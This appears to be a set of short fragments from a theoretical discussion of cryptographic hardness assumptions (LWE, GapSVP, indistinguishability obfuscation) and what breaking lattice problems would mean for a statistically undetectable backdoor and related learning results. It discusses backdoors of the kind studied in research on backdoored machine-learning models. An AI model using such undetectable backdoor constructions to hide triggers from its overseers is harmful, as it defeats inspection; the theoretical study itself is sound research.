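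If an attacker could find lattice vectors within a polynomial factor of the shortest, the statistically undetectable backdoor would remain secret, but its power would be in doubt. The pairs (x, M·Ax), for whole-number vectors x and a large multiplier M, form a lattice in which Snoogle's key gives a short vector. The attacker could use this lattice to find collisions within roughly the same factor of Snoogle's, so the backdoor's strength would be at most polynomial instead of exponential.

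The proof of power might formally survive an LWE algorithm that runs on ordinary computers. The proof can assume that finding short vectors is hard, while the known classical reductions would turn the LWE algorithm into one that answers the yes-or-no question GapSVP. Relying on this difference would be unwise, since the best known attacks on LWE also work by finding short vectors.

One-way functions could still exist, and if they do, signatures, pseudorandom functions and the general limit on learning circuits would remain. The robust-learning task based on shifted lattice points would become easy. One proof that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn would no longer apply, but another relies on problems related to factoring.

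The pairing-based constructions of iO from 2022 and 2024 do not use LWE, so they would remain secure on ordinary computers if LWE were broken. The lattice constructions, the main alternative against quantum computers, would fail. An attacker with both Shor's algorithm and an efficient LWE algorithm could break both main families of iO, but still could not forge hash-based signatures or reliably recognize the statistically hidden backdoor.
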